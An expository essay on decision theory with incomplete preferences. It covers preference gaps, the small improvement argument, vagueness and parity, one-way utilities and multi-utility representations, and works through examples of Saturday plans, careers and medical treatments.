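# Choosing with Partial Orderings and Subjective Probabilities

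## Preferences, utility functions and probabilities

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and values should fit together and what it is reasonable for the agent to choose given both. The agent is usually a person but can be anything able to deliberate and act. Orthodox decision theory has two strong requirements. First, the agent must be able to compare any two options, well enough that a single number, called a utility, can represent each option's place in her ranking. Second, she must have a definite degree of belief, called a subjective probability, in every circumstance that affects how her options turn out. An agent with a partial ordering fails the first requirement because her ranking leaves some pairs of options uncompared. She may still meet the second, and many theorists think she should.

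### Preferences and gaps

Suppose that Nora has a free Saturday, with fine weather certain, and four ways to spend it: a walk along the coast, a visit to the museum, the early showing of a film, or the late showing of the same film. Nora weakly prefers option A to option B, written A ≽ B, when she considers A at least as good as B. Her attitude to any pair depends on whether A ≽ B holds and whether B ≽ A holds. If only A ≽ B holds, she strictly prefers A (A ≻ B). If both hold, she is indifferent (A ~ B), meaning that she ranks the two as exactly equal. If neither holds, there is a preference gap, meaning that she neither prefers one of the two nor ranks them as equal.

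Suppose Nora strictly prefers both the walk and the museum to either showing of the film, and is indifferent between the showings. She cannot rank the walk and the museum, because the walk would be good for her health, the museum would teach her something, and she has found no rate at which to trade health for learning.

Whether there can be such a thing as a gap depends on what a preference is. On the revealed-preference view, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, a preference is a pattern in what the agent chooses. Nora will do something on Saturday, so on this view her choice fills every gap, as Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman gives a good reason to side with them in *Rationality,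 Preferences, and Utility Theory*. Romeo takes poison when he could have eloped with Juliet, because he believes that she is dead, and nobody would infer that he prefers death to eloping. Choices are evidence of preferences only for someone who already knows what the chooser believes. (And if Nora does go to the museum, that one act fits a strict preference, a tie or a gap equally well.)

Most of the orthodox theory depends on weak preference being complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. They are transitive if, whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C, A ≽ C. Nora's preferences are transitive but incomplete.

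Transitivity has the better claim to be a requirement of reason, but it has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) includes a classic counterexample with a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups may call them equally good, yet clearly prefer the first cup to the last, which has 999 grains. One can reply that the drinker merely cannot discriminate finely enough, and that an ideally rational agent could. The philosopher John Broome goes further and takes transitivity to be part of what "better than" means, much as it is part of what "longer than" means. A practical argument for transitivity is that an agent whose strict preferences run in a circle will pay for a series of trades that brings her back to where she started.

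Completeness is harder to defend. Steele and Stefánsson question whether an agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. They report that many theorists think rationality governs the judgements an agent holds but does not require her to hold one about every pair. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists instead require that the gaps can be filled without breaking any other requirement. Nora meets this condition because her ranking would remain transitive whether she came to prefer the walk, prefer the museum or rank them as equal.

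Some gaps in a preference ordering exist only because the person lacks knowledge or hasn't reflected enough, and these can be closed in only one way. Others could be closed in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. There may also be gaps that no amount of thought will close. The *Preferences* entry gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

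### Orderings with ties and orderings with gaps

Mathematicians classify orderings by whether they allow ties, gaps or both. The usual names are confusing because different authors use them for different kinds of ordering.

| Type of ordering | Ties between distinct options | Gaps | Nora's Saturday as an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ordering (also "weak ordering" or "total preorder") | allowed | ruled out | walk ≻ museum ≻ early showing ~ late showing |
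| Incomplete preorder | allowed | present | walk and museum unranked; both ≻ early showing ~ late showing |
| Partial order in the strict mathematical sense | ruled out | allowed | walk and museum unranked; both ≻ the film, which has a single showing |

All three are transitive, and in all three each option is at least as good as itself. Only the mathematicians' partial order must also be antisymmetric, meaning that A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold only when A and B are the same option. Nora's real preferences break this condition because she ranks the two showings as equal even though they are different options. If the two showings are treated as one item, "the film", her preferences form a partial order.

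Many authors skip the repair and call any transitive ordering with gaps a partial ordering, whether or not it also has ties. The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, is one of them. The loose usage is the more convenient one for decision theory, because people plainly have ties as well as gaps, and in this sense a partial ordering is simply a transitive ordering that may leave some pairs unranked. ("Complete ordering" has its own ambiguity. The *Preferences* entry reserves the name for orderings without ties.)

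### Numbers for a ranking

Suppose Nora did prefer the walk to the museum, so that her ordering were complete. A utility function assigns a real number to each option, and it represents her preferences when u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Assigning 3 to the walk, 2 to the museum and 1 to each showing would represent her preferences, as would assigning 100, 7 and 0.

Hausman imagines someone writing her options on lined paper, with better options on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. She then numbers the rows however she likes, as long as higher rows get higher numbers. The result is an ordinal utility function, which represents only the order of her options. The gap between 100 and 7 does not mean that Nora likes the walk much more, and utility in this sense is not a quantity of pleasure that she is trying to accumulate.

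For a finite set of options, a utility function that represents the agent's preferences exists if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness gives every option a row on Hausman's sheet of paper, and transitivity ensures that no option needs two. Numbering the rows in order of preference then gives a utility function. Conversely, of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so preferences that match the numbers exactly must be complete. Infinite sets need a further condition, continuity. A buyer who ranks cars by fuel efficiency, using acceleration only to break ties, violates continuity if both qualities vary continuously.

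If we restore Nora's gap between the walk and the museum, no assignment of numbers fits her preferences exactly. Giving either option a higher number wrongly implies that she prefers it, and giving them equal numbers implies that they are interchangeable, which is often false for choices of this kind. We can instead require only that A gets a higher number than B whenever A ≻ B, without requiring the converse. The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 1 then fit Nora's Saturday, but so do 2, 3, 1 and 1, and someone who saw only one of these lists couldn't tell her strict preferences from her gap.

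### Optimal and maximal options

An available option is optimal when the agent weakly prefers it to every other available option. It is maximal when she strictly prefers no other available option to it.

Nora's menu of four has two maximal options and no optimal one. The walk and the museum are both maximal because she strictly prefers no other option to either. Neither is optimal, because she regards neither as at least as good as the other. The two film showings are neither maximal nor optimal. If the museum closes for the day, the walk becomes optimal. If the coast path closes too, only the showings remain, and both are optimal because a tie, unlike a gap, makes each at least as good as the other.

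With complete preferences the distinction vanishes: if Nora does not strictly prefer B to A, completeness leaves only A ≽ B, so every maximal option is optimal. With gaps, an optimal option may be missing, but a finite menu always has a maximal one so long as preferences are transitive. Start with any option and, whenever there is something she strictly prefers, move to it. Transitivity rules out coming back to an earlier option, and the menu is finite, so the moves must stop somewhere, and wherever they stop is maximal. (Readers of Hausman should know that he calls "maximal" what is here optimal.)

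Sen argues that a maximal option is enough for a reasoned choice. In his example, Ashraf can stop a terrorist group from destroying the historic city of Nineveh, which would kill nobody, or from murdering a thousand people elsewhere, but he cannot do both. Ashraf may think as hard as anyone could and still conclude that neither rescue is at least as good as the other. Sen regards this conclusion as a correct answer that Ashraf reached by reasoning. Ashraf can still rank many other pairs with confidence. For example, he can judge that losing Nineveh would be better than losing the whole of Syria.

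Sen also allows for more provisional gaps, where the agent must act while it still lacks information or has not finished thinking. Sen calls this pressure "decisional inescapability" in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better, should have eaten from either.

Hausman is less accommodating. He doesn't think it is irrational to be unable to rank some alternatives, but he suggests treating completeness as a boundary condition on rational choice, because people who cannot compare alternatives cannot choose between them on the basis of reasons. That seems right about the last step of Nora's choice, between the walk and the museum, but it is not right about the whole choice, because she has good reason to rule out both showings of the film. A theory that applied only to complete preferences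 would miss this.

### States, acts and outcomes

So far the weather has been certain. We now leave open whether Saturday will be dry or wet, and set the film aside. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the best-known treatment of choice under uncertainty, describes such problems in terms of states, outcomes and acts. A state is a way the world may be, which the agent does not control. An outcome is what she ends up with, and an act assigns an outcome to each state.

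| Act | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | pleasant walk | soaking |
| Museum | museum visit | museum visit |

Savage's scheme puts the agent's beliefs and her values in different places. She has beliefs about the states, and she values the outcomes. Expected-utility theory combines them by multiplying the utility of each outcome by the probability of the state that leads to it, and adding up. For an act f and states s, with f(s) the outcome of f in s, the formula is

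EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)).

For this calculation, suppose that Nora can rank all three outcomes and that her utilities are 1 for the pleasant walk, 0.6 for the museum and 0 for the soaking. Her degree of belief that it will be dry is 0.5. Then

EU(walk) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

EU(museum) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6

and the theory recommends the museum. The walk would win if her probability of a dry day rose above 0.6.

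Expected utility depends on the distances between the utilities as well as their order. Squaring Nora's three utilities keeps the outcomes in the same order, at 1, 0.36 and 0, but the museum now has an expected utility of 0.36 against 0.5 for the walk, so the recommendation flips. The formula therefore needs a cardinal utility, in which the distances carry information, rather than a merely ordinal one. Like a temperature scale, a cardinal utility scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. Multiplying Nora's original utilities by 10 and adding 5 gives expected utilities of 10 for the walk and 11 for the museum, so the recommendation is still the museum.

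The distances come from preferences over lotteries, an idea Frank Ramsey had in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944. Suppose Nora can choose between the museum for certain and a lottery that gives her the pleasant walk with probability p and the soaking otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.6, the museum lies six tenths of the way up from the soaking to the pleasant walk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions if and only if there is a cardinal utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The first two conditions are completeness and transitivity. The third, continuity, guarantees that there is such a p for any outcome ranked between two others. The fourth, independence, requires that mixing two options with the same third prize, at the same odds,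 does not change the preference between them.

That procedure assumes that the agent's preferences are complete. An agent with incomplete preferences may find the lottery clearly worse than the museum at p = 0.3 and clearly better at p = 0.9, but be unable to rank the two over a wide range in between. In that case, no single number represents the museum's utility.

The formula's other input was Nora's probability of 0.5, which has to come from somewhere. Unlike a lottery, the weather has no stated odds, and even good regional records leave her to judge how far they apply to this particular Saturday. Savage's answer was that her preferences among acts, if they obey his axioms, determine a unique probability for each state. Hausman applies the same theory to known odds and to subjective degrees of belief, and concedes that doing so begs the question against anyone who thinks deeper ignorance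 calls for different principles.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides expected-utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and the rule that combines them, and lists incommensurable goods and imprecise probabilities among the main challenges to it. The first challenge raises the question of whether an agent's values must be complete, so that every outcome has a place on one scale. The second raises the question of whether she must assign a single probability to every state, even one she knows almost nothing about. Answering one question does not settle the other, since Nora could believe to degree 0.5 that it will be dry and still be unable to rank a pleasant walk against the museum, or she could rank every outcome and have no definite degree of belief about the weather.

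## Two careers and a small raise: what equal utility leaves out

Irene can become a lawyer or a clarinettist. She knows what each career would be like, has thought about the choice for months, and prefers neither to the other. (The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the same two careers in 1986 to argue that some options cannot be ranked.) If Irene has a utility function, her preferences are complete, so she must be indifferent between the two careers, and both must get the same number, say 50.

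Giving law and music the same number constrains how Irene ranks them against any other option. If teaching has a utility of 40 and medicine 60, she must prefer both law and music to teaching, and medicine to both. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield define A and B as equal in value if and only if neither is better than the other and any third thing C is better than A exactly when it is better than B, and worse than A exactly when it is worse than B. Indifference in this sense is demanding, because each career must be able to replace the other in any comparison.

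Suppose the law firm adds $1,000 to the salary. Irene slightly prefers the better-paid legal career to the original one, so its utility must be above 50, say 51. Music still has a utility of 50, so she must now prefer law to music. But many people in her position would still have no preference, because an extra $1,000 is too little to settle whether to be a lawyer or a musician.

Assigning other utilities would not help. Irene has no preference between the original careers, so music must have the same utility as law without the raise. She still does not prefer law when the raise is added, so music must have at least the utility of law with the raise. No number meets both conditions, because the raise makes law better and so increases its utility.

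### The argument step by step

Philosophers call this the small improvement argument. Ronald de Sousa used it against completeness in 1974, with the example of a woman who will not rank her virtue against either $1,000 or $1,500, though she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. The best-known version is by the philosopher Ruth Chang, who compares a career in law with one in philosophy and adds the $1,000 raise. In the argument below, L is the original legal career, L+ is the same career with the raise, and M is the career in music.

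1. Irene prefers neither L to M nor M to L.
2. She prefers L+ to L.
3. She does not prefer L+ to M.
4. If L+ ≻ L and L ~ M, then L+ ≻ M.
5. So she is not indifferent between L and M (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So there is a preference gap between L and M (from 1 and 5).

Premises 1 to 3 describe Irene. Premise 4 is an instance of PI-transitivity, which links a strict preference (P) to an indifference (I) and follows from the transitivity of weak preference. If L+ ≽ L and L ≽ M, then L+ ≽ M. If M ≽ L+ also held, then L ≽ M and M ≽ L+ would give L ≽ L+, which contradicts premise 2. So L+ ≻ M.

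Some versions leave out premise 4 and substitute M for L on the assumption that L ~ M. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* (2023), points out that this still assumes transitivity. Indifference is not identity, so the substitution is legitimate only if indifferent options are interchangeable in every comparison, and that assumption entails PI-transitivity.

Giving law and music equal utility doesn't imply that they are the same thing. Nora was indifferent between two showings of a film and could still tell them apart. But a single number for each option can't distinguish an agent who ranks the two as equal from one who hasn't ranked them at all. An extra dollar is enough to break a tie, while an agent who hasn't ranked the options may still have no preference after a much larger raise. Irene, for example, might have no preference at any raise up to $40,000 and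 prefer law beyond that. The size of that range reflects something about her values that no single number for music can express.

### Exactly how much transitivity

*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) proves that, given the first three premises, L and M are unranked if and only if PI-transitivity holds among the three options.

The argument also works if one of the options gets slightly worse. Bales and colleagues describe an agent who has no preference between bowling and a picnic, and still has none when the tram fare to the picnic goes up by ten cents. This version uses IP-transitivity, the condition that if x ~ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z. In another version, the change is neutral. Van Hees and colleagues imagine a music lover who is indifferent between two Bob Dylan concerts in Amsterdam. She has no strict preference between the first concert and a Bayreuth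 performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, but she prefers the second concert to the opera because Dylan sang a particular song that night. The conclusion that she cannot rank the first concert against the opera requires II-transitivity, the condition that if x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ~ z.

A weaker assumption, Suzumura consistency, is enough to show that there is a gap somewhere among the three options. Named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, it rules out any circle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. Suppose Irene were indifferent between L and M. If she also weakly preferred M to L+, her preferences would form the circle L ≽ M ≽ L+ ≻ L, which Suzumura consistency rules out. So she does not weakly prefer M to L+, and by premise 3 she does not strictly prefer L+ to M, which leaves L+ and M unranked. The gap is therefore either between music and the original legal career or between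 music and the improved one, and in both cases Irene has no utility function.

### Giving up transitivity instead

Raleigh shows that one can run the argument backwards. If we keep premises 1 to 3 and assume completeness, Irene must be indifferent between L and M. Since she prefers L+ to L but not to M, PI-transitivity is then false. Her three attitudes are inconsistent with completeness and PI-transitivity together, but the argument does not determine which of the two to reject. Raleigh therefore considers it a red herring as a free-standing case against completeness, because one must still decide which assumption is more secure.

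Van Hees and colleagues also point out that premises 1 to 3 are compatible with the complete ranking L ~ M, M ~ L+ and L+ ≻ L, which is intransitive but contains no cycle of strict preferences. Irene still has optimal options under this ranking, because L+ and M are each at least as good as everything else on the menu. But the ranking violates Suzumura consistency, whereas any incomplete ranking that fits the premises satisfies it. They conclude that, if Suzumura consistency is enough for rational choice, the argument reveals a problem for rational choice only when the ranking is complete.

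Giving up completeness seems better than giving up transitivity, since an agent who does not rank two options has at least not contradicted herself. Raleigh has a weak intuition in favour of transitivity, and the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. However, the argument for transitivity from circular trades assumes completeness, as Raleigh notes, and some philosophers think an agent who foresees the trades can refuse them. Agents with incomplete preferences also face a version of this problem, which comes up later with a chain of trades. Raleigh also reports survey work by Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter which suggests that a significant majority of people violate transitivity in cases like Irene's. The result is hard to interpret, since people who call two careers equally good may only mean that they cannot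 say which is better.

Giving up transitivity doesn't help a defender of utility functions, because a utility function requires transitivity as well as completeness. The only way to keep a utility function is to deny that a rational person could have all three attitudes.

Bales and colleagues think that such attitudes can be rational, and they offer a harsher example than a choice of careers. You can save your mother from a flood or your father from an avalanche, but not both, and you have no preference about whom to save. You then remember that the government offers free grief counselling only to relatives of flood victims. If your mother died, you would rather have the counselling than not, but it hardly follows that you must save your father. They also argue that people can hold only finitely many things in mind, while completeness requires coherent preferences over infinitely many outcomes.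 This is a good reason to think that real people's preferences have gaps somewhere, but it does not show that there is a gap between two careers that someone has studied for months.

### Ignorance and vagueness

The legal philosopher Donald Regan argued in 1989 that a fully rational person would never be justified in making all three of Irene's judgements. He thought she should conclude only that she is uncertain how the careers compare. Law may be worse than music by far more than $1,000 can make up, or it may be better even without the raise.

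Andersson and Herlitz reply in *Value Incommensurability* (2022) that more study and expert advice do not seem to help in hard cases of this kind. Regan also has difficulty explaining why the raise leaves Irene unmoved. If she were merely uncertain and had a definite estimate of each career's value, a guaranteed $1,000 would break a tie between equal estimates. Regan would have to add that Irene has no definite estimates, which comes close to admitting the gap.

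A more serious rival explanation is vagueness. Espinoza (2008) argues in *The small improvement argument* that the argument fails to distinguish options that cannot be compared from options whose comparison is indeterminate because "better than" is vague. On a common account of vagueness, a vague expression has many "sharpenings", each a permissible way of making it precise, and a sentence is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. One sharpening of "better career" might weight salary heavily, and another might weight artistic work heavily. Each sharpening ranks law and music completely and transitively, so premises 1 to 3 are not all true on any sharpening. They seem true together because some sharpenings rank law higher and others rank music higher, so neither career is definitely better.

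The philosopher John Broome defends this view in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection. He distinguishes soft incommensurateness, which is just vagueness, from hard incommensurateness, where it is definitely true that neither option is better and that they are not equally good. The difference shows up if the career in music stays fixed while the lawyer's salary rises from a pittance to a fortune. Law is definitely worse than music at the lowest salary and definitely better at the highest. At some salaries in between, it is borderline whether law is worse, and at some it is borderline whether law is better. If these two ranges are the same, all the incommensurateness is soft. If they are separate, the salaries between them are cases of hard incommensurateness.

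### Broome's collapsing argument

Broome first argued in 1997 that hard incommensurateness cannot exist alongside vagueness. His main premise is the collapsing principle, here applied to "better than":

If X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X.

The idea behind the collapsing principle is that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is still open whether Y is better than X, this asymmetry should be enough to put Y ahead. Now suppose law and music were incommensurate in the hard sense over some range of salaries. Just above that range, music is definitely not better than law, but it is borderline whether law is better than music. By the collapsing principle, law is then definitely better, which contradicts the assumption that the case is borderline. So the range cannot exist if "better than" has any borderline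 cases above it, as it surely does.

The collapsing principle does not hold in general. Erik Carlson called it dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004), and Broome now accepts a counterexample by Luke Elson. Elson prefers to spend his holidays in large countries, but does not otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and it is not definitely false that France is better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. But this requires France to be definitely large, since the two are equally good on any sharpening of "large" that excludes France. The same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely not large, so the principle leads to a contradiction.

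Broome replies that Elson deliberately gave the example an unusual feature, since most comparisons do not treat everything below a threshold as equally good. He thinks the principle may still hold in ordinary cases. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker version, whose conclusion is that Y is definitely either better than X or equally good. This version avoids Elson's counterexample and still rules out hard incommensurateness, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it.

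Broome's other formal argument is that law should gain on music gradually as the lawyer's salary rises. Vagueness explains this gradation, because each raise makes law better than music on more of the sharpenings. In a hard stretch, law is definitely not better than music at any salary within it, so the progress seems to stop. Broome admits that the gradation could be explained in other ways, and he considers neither formal argument conclusive.

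Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability and offers a model of value that allows both. On this model, one option is better than another when we are rationally required to prefer it. If either preference is rationally permissible, neither option is better. The limits of the permissible range may be vague, but it can still be clear in the middle of the range that Irene may prefer either career. Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without the principle he refuted, arguing that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of incommensurability. The case for the vagueness view therefore rests on how well vagueness explains hard choices, and the collapsing argument adds little to that case.

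Even if Broome is right, Irene does not get her utility function back. Each sharpening of her preferences has one, but nothing in her values selects a single sharpening. (One response is to keep a whole set of utility functions, as in the comparison of medical treatments that comes next.)

### Parity

Chang draws a different conclusion from the same cases. In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), she argues that the things we value are never incomparable, and that there are more ways to compare them than philosophers have supposed. She adds a fourth relation, being "on a par", to better, worse and equally good.

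Chang's "chaining argument" for comparability goes roughly as follows. Suppose we cut the lawyer's salary by $1,000 at a time until law is clearly worse than music, and so comparable to it. Chang assumes that when two options are very different in value, a small change in one respect cannot make them incomparable if they were comparable before. If we then restore the salary in $1,000 steps, the careers must remain comparable at every step, including the original salary. Yet at that salary neither is better, and the small improvement argument shows that they are not equally good. So some other relation must hold between them.

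Several philosophers have questioned this argument. Its central assumption looks like the one behind the paradox of the heap, where removing a single grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. If "comparable" has borderline cases, a series of small changes could turn comparable options into incomparable ones without any single change appearing to do so.

Parity may matter a good deal to how a person ought to deliberate, since it would give her a positive fact about how the careers compare. It matters less to the structure of an ordering. If Irene considers law and music on a par, she does not regard either as at least as good as the other, so her ordering leaves them unranked, just as it would if she considered them incomparable. Bales and colleagues treat parity and incomparability alike.

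### Must every comparison have an answer?

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, think that there are no incomparable values and no fourth relation either. They argue that every comparative in natural language obeys a principle called Comparability: if x and y are each at least as F as themselves, then x is at least as F as y or y is at least as F as x. (The opening condition excludes absurd comparisons, such as asking which of two numbers is bluer.)

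Dorr and colleagues want to treat Comparability as part of the logic of comparatives, as most people treat transitivity. Anyone who hears that John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary "glofer" than Fred can conclude that John is "glofer" than Fred, without knowing what the word means. They argue that several other patterns of reasoning that seem just as valid depend on Comparability.

One group of their arguments uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity: if x is good and y is not good, then x is better than y. This sounds undeniable, but it creates a problem for anyone who believes in gaps. Suppose music is incomparable with law both before and after the raise, and the raise is just enough to make law a good career. If music is a good career, it is better than law without the raise. If it is not a good career, law with the raise is better than music. Either way, music is comparable with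 one of the two legal careers after all. The same reasoning applies to "very good" and "fairly good", so a believer in gaps would have to explain why no such threshold ever falls between the two legal careers.

*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) responds to these arguments and defends the possibility of incomparable values. One way to resist the arguments is to accept only the weaker principle that if x is good and y is at least as good as x, then y is good. Dorr and colleagues also endorse this principle. When x is good and y is not, it implies only that y is not at least as good as x. We need Comparability to conclude that x is better. So Strong Monotonicity has to be convincing in its own right, and someone who already takes gaps seriously can reasonably ask for more than its initial appeal.

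People most often reject Comparability because many comparatives combine several dimensions. In an example from the philosopher Hans Kamp, Jones is quicker-witted than Smith, but Smith is much better at mathematical problems, and we have no rule for weighing the two abilities. Dorr and colleagues can allow that it is vague whether either of them is cleverer, because they accept that a statement of the form "P or not P" is true even when P is vague. On their view, it can be true that either law is at least as good as music or music is at least as good as law, even if neither part is definitely true.

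Their principle also covers verbs, such as "likes at least as much as", so it counts against gaps in preference as well as value. But if a preference is a judgement that explains choice, Irene may not have made one. Even if there must be an answer to whether she likes one option at least as much as the other, that doesn't give her a ranking to choose by.

### Restoring the numbers

One way to eliminate gaps is to put values in a strict order of priority. Such orderings are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words this way, with the second letter mattering only when the first letters match. Irene could rank careers by the quality of the work and use salary only to break ties. Her preferences would then be complete and transitive, but they would not be the ones she started with. No raise could reverse the ranking if law and music differed at all in the quality of the work, and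 one extra dollar would decide it if they were exactly equal.

On a continuous scale, this approach also leaves her without a utility function. The classic example goes back to Gérard Debreu, and *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2026) gives a short proof. Let the quality of the work and the salary each take any value from 0 to 1, and suppose that a utility function u represents Irene's lexicographic preferences. For each quality t, she prefers the best-paid career to the worst-paid, so u(t, 1) is greater than u(t, 0), and there is an interval between them. The intervals for different qualities cannot overlap, because she prefers even the worst-paid career of a higher quality to the best-paid career of a lower one. Each interval contains a rational number, and these numbers are all different because the intervals do not overlap. But there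 are uncountably many qualities and only countably many rational numbers, so u cannot exist.

The other repair leaves the gap in the ordering and requires less of the numbers, which is how two lists of numbers were fitted to Nora's Saturday. A one-way utility, or Richter-Peleg representation, respects every strict preference and every tie but places no condition on unranked pairs. If law is assigned 50 and law with the raise 51, music can be assigned any number.

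| Number for music | Order that the numbers give |
|---|---|
| 49 | law with the raise, law, music |
| 50 | law with the raise, then law and music level |
| 50.5 | law with the raise, music, law |
| 51 | law with the raise and music level, then law |
| 60 | music, law with the raise, law |

All five assignments respect Irene's one strict preference, but each also adds rankings she does not have. Gorno and Monteiro show that a one-way utility can exist only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent. The intransitive ranking L ~ M ~ L+ with L+ ≻ L therefore has none, because the two ties would require equal utility for all three options, while the strict preference would require L+ to have more than L. Unlike this intransitive indifference, the gaps in Irene's preferences still allow a one-way utility.

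A one-way utility is also useful for choosing, because the option with the highest number is always maximal. Anything Irene strictly preferred to it would have a higher number. But options with lower numbers may also be maximal. With music at 60, an adviser who followed the numbers would always recommend music, although Irene could just as reasonably choose law.

Gorno and Monteiro prove that if a transitive preference has a one-way utility, then for any given menu it has one whose highest-scoring options are exactly the maximal ones. The function may have to change with the menu, as in Irene's case. Music and law are both maximal when she chooses between them, with or without the raise, so they must have equal scores. Music must therefore have 50 when law comes without the raise and 51 when law comes with it.

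## Two medical treatments: ordering options by several utility functions

Tomas is ill and must choose between two treatments. The long treatment would give him 20 more years of life at 70% of full quality, and the gentle treatment would give him 15 more years at 90%. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) uses these figures to illustrate a choice where a patient might struggle to state a clear preference.

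Health economists often score treatments by multiplying years by quality, which gives the long treatment 14 and the gentle treatment 13.5. Tomas thinks this formula is reasonable, but he also sees a case for giving quality more weight by squaring it, which gives the long treatment 9.8 and the gentle treatment 12.15. Both formulas are illustrations and do not come from Karni and Vierø. Tomas accepts both and knows no way to choose between them, so he considers one treatment at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on both formulas.

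| Treatment | Years × quality | Years × quality² |
|---|---|---|
| Long: 20 years at 70% | 14 | 9.8 |
| Improved long: 20.5 years at 70% | 14.35 | 10.045 |
| Gentle: 15 years at 90% | 13.5 | 12.15 |

The two formulas together are a multi-utility representation of Tomas's preferences. He cannot rank the long and gentle treatments against each other, because each scores higher on one function. An extra half-year raises the long treatment's score on both functions, so he strictly prefers the improved version to the original, but he still cannot rank it against the gentle treatment. No single utility function could reproduce this pattern, for the same reason that none could reproduce Irene's.

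The two functions also determine how large an improvement would be enough to settle Tomas's preference. He prefers the gentle treatment to fewer than about 19.3 years at 70% quality. If he could have more than about 24.8 years at that quality, he would prefer that to the gentle treatment. Between those lengths he has no preference. Karni and Vierø measure the incompleteness of a person's tastes similarly, as the difference between the smallest and largest sums of money that the person cannot rank against a given lottery.

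Irene's preferences can also be represented this way, using two of the five lists of numbers that fitted them. Both lists put law with the raise above law without it, but music comes last on the list where it is at 49 and first on the list where it is at 60. Together, they reproduce her one strict preference and both of her gaps.

### The multi-utility theorem

When the results of the options are certain, any transitive ordering has a multi-utility representation. One such representation has a function for each option A that assigns 1 to everything at least as good as A and 0 to everything else. If X ≽ Y, then by transitivity every function that assigns 1 to Y also assigns 1 to X. If X is not at least as good as Y, the function for Y assigns 1 to Y and 0 to X. But the distances between these numbers are arbitrary, so the functions don't help to compare real treatments, which are lotteries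 over years and quality.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked out when a set of functions can represent preferences over lotteries. Their prizes form a compact metric space, such as all combinations of 0 to 50 years with a quality from 0 to 1. The theorem has three axioms:

- Weak preference is transitive, and every lottery is at least as good as itself.
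- Independence: for any lotteries p, q and r and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1, p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.
- Continuity: if pₙ ≽ qₙ for every n, and the two sequences of lotteries converge to p and q, then p ≽ q.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that

p ≽ q exactly when E(p, u) ≥ E(q, u) for every u in U,

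where E(p, u) is the expected value of u under the lottery p. If the preferences are also complete, a single function is enough, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

Independence applies to gaps in the ranking as well as to preferences. If Tomas cannot rank the two treatments, he still cannot rank them when there is a 10% chance that the hospital will cancel whichever one he picks and give him standard care instead. Continuity rules out a patient who gives quality absolute priority over length. Such a patient would prefer five years at any quality above 70% to twenty years at 70%, but in the limit, where both options are at 70%, he would prefer the twenty years.

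The proof is geometric. A move from lottery q to lottery p can be described by a list of how much probability each prize gains or loses. Independence implies that if two moves have the same list, both are improvements or neither is. It also implies that an improvement scaled up or down is still an improvement, and transitivity implies that two improvements add up to another one. The improvements therefore form a convex cone, and continuity makes the cone closed. For each utility function, the moves that do not lower its expected value form a half-space, and a closed convex cone is the intersection of the half-spaces that contain it. With complete preferences, every move or its reverse is an improvement, so the cone is itself a half-space (or the whole space, if the agent is indifferent between everything). Tomas's cone is the wedge where two half-spaces overlap, and there is a gap when neither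 a move nor its reverse lies in the wedge.

Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, makes this geometry explicit and uses it to settle a question left open by Dubra and colleagues. They had asked whether the theorem also holds for simple lotteries, which have only finitely many possible prizes, when the set of outcomes is arbitrary. With the continuity condition suited to that setting, the theorem holds if the set of outcomes is countable but not if it is uncountable. If Tomas's doctors recorded life in months and quality in whole percentages, their outcomes would be countable, so this limit would not affect them.

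*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) applies similar geometry without lotteries, by treating moves between options as quantities to add and subtract. With finitely many options, a finite list of linear inequalities describes all the utility functions that fit the preferences, and the comparisons that hold under all of these functions are exactly those in the original ordering. Irene's list has one inequality, u(law with the raise) ≥ u(law).

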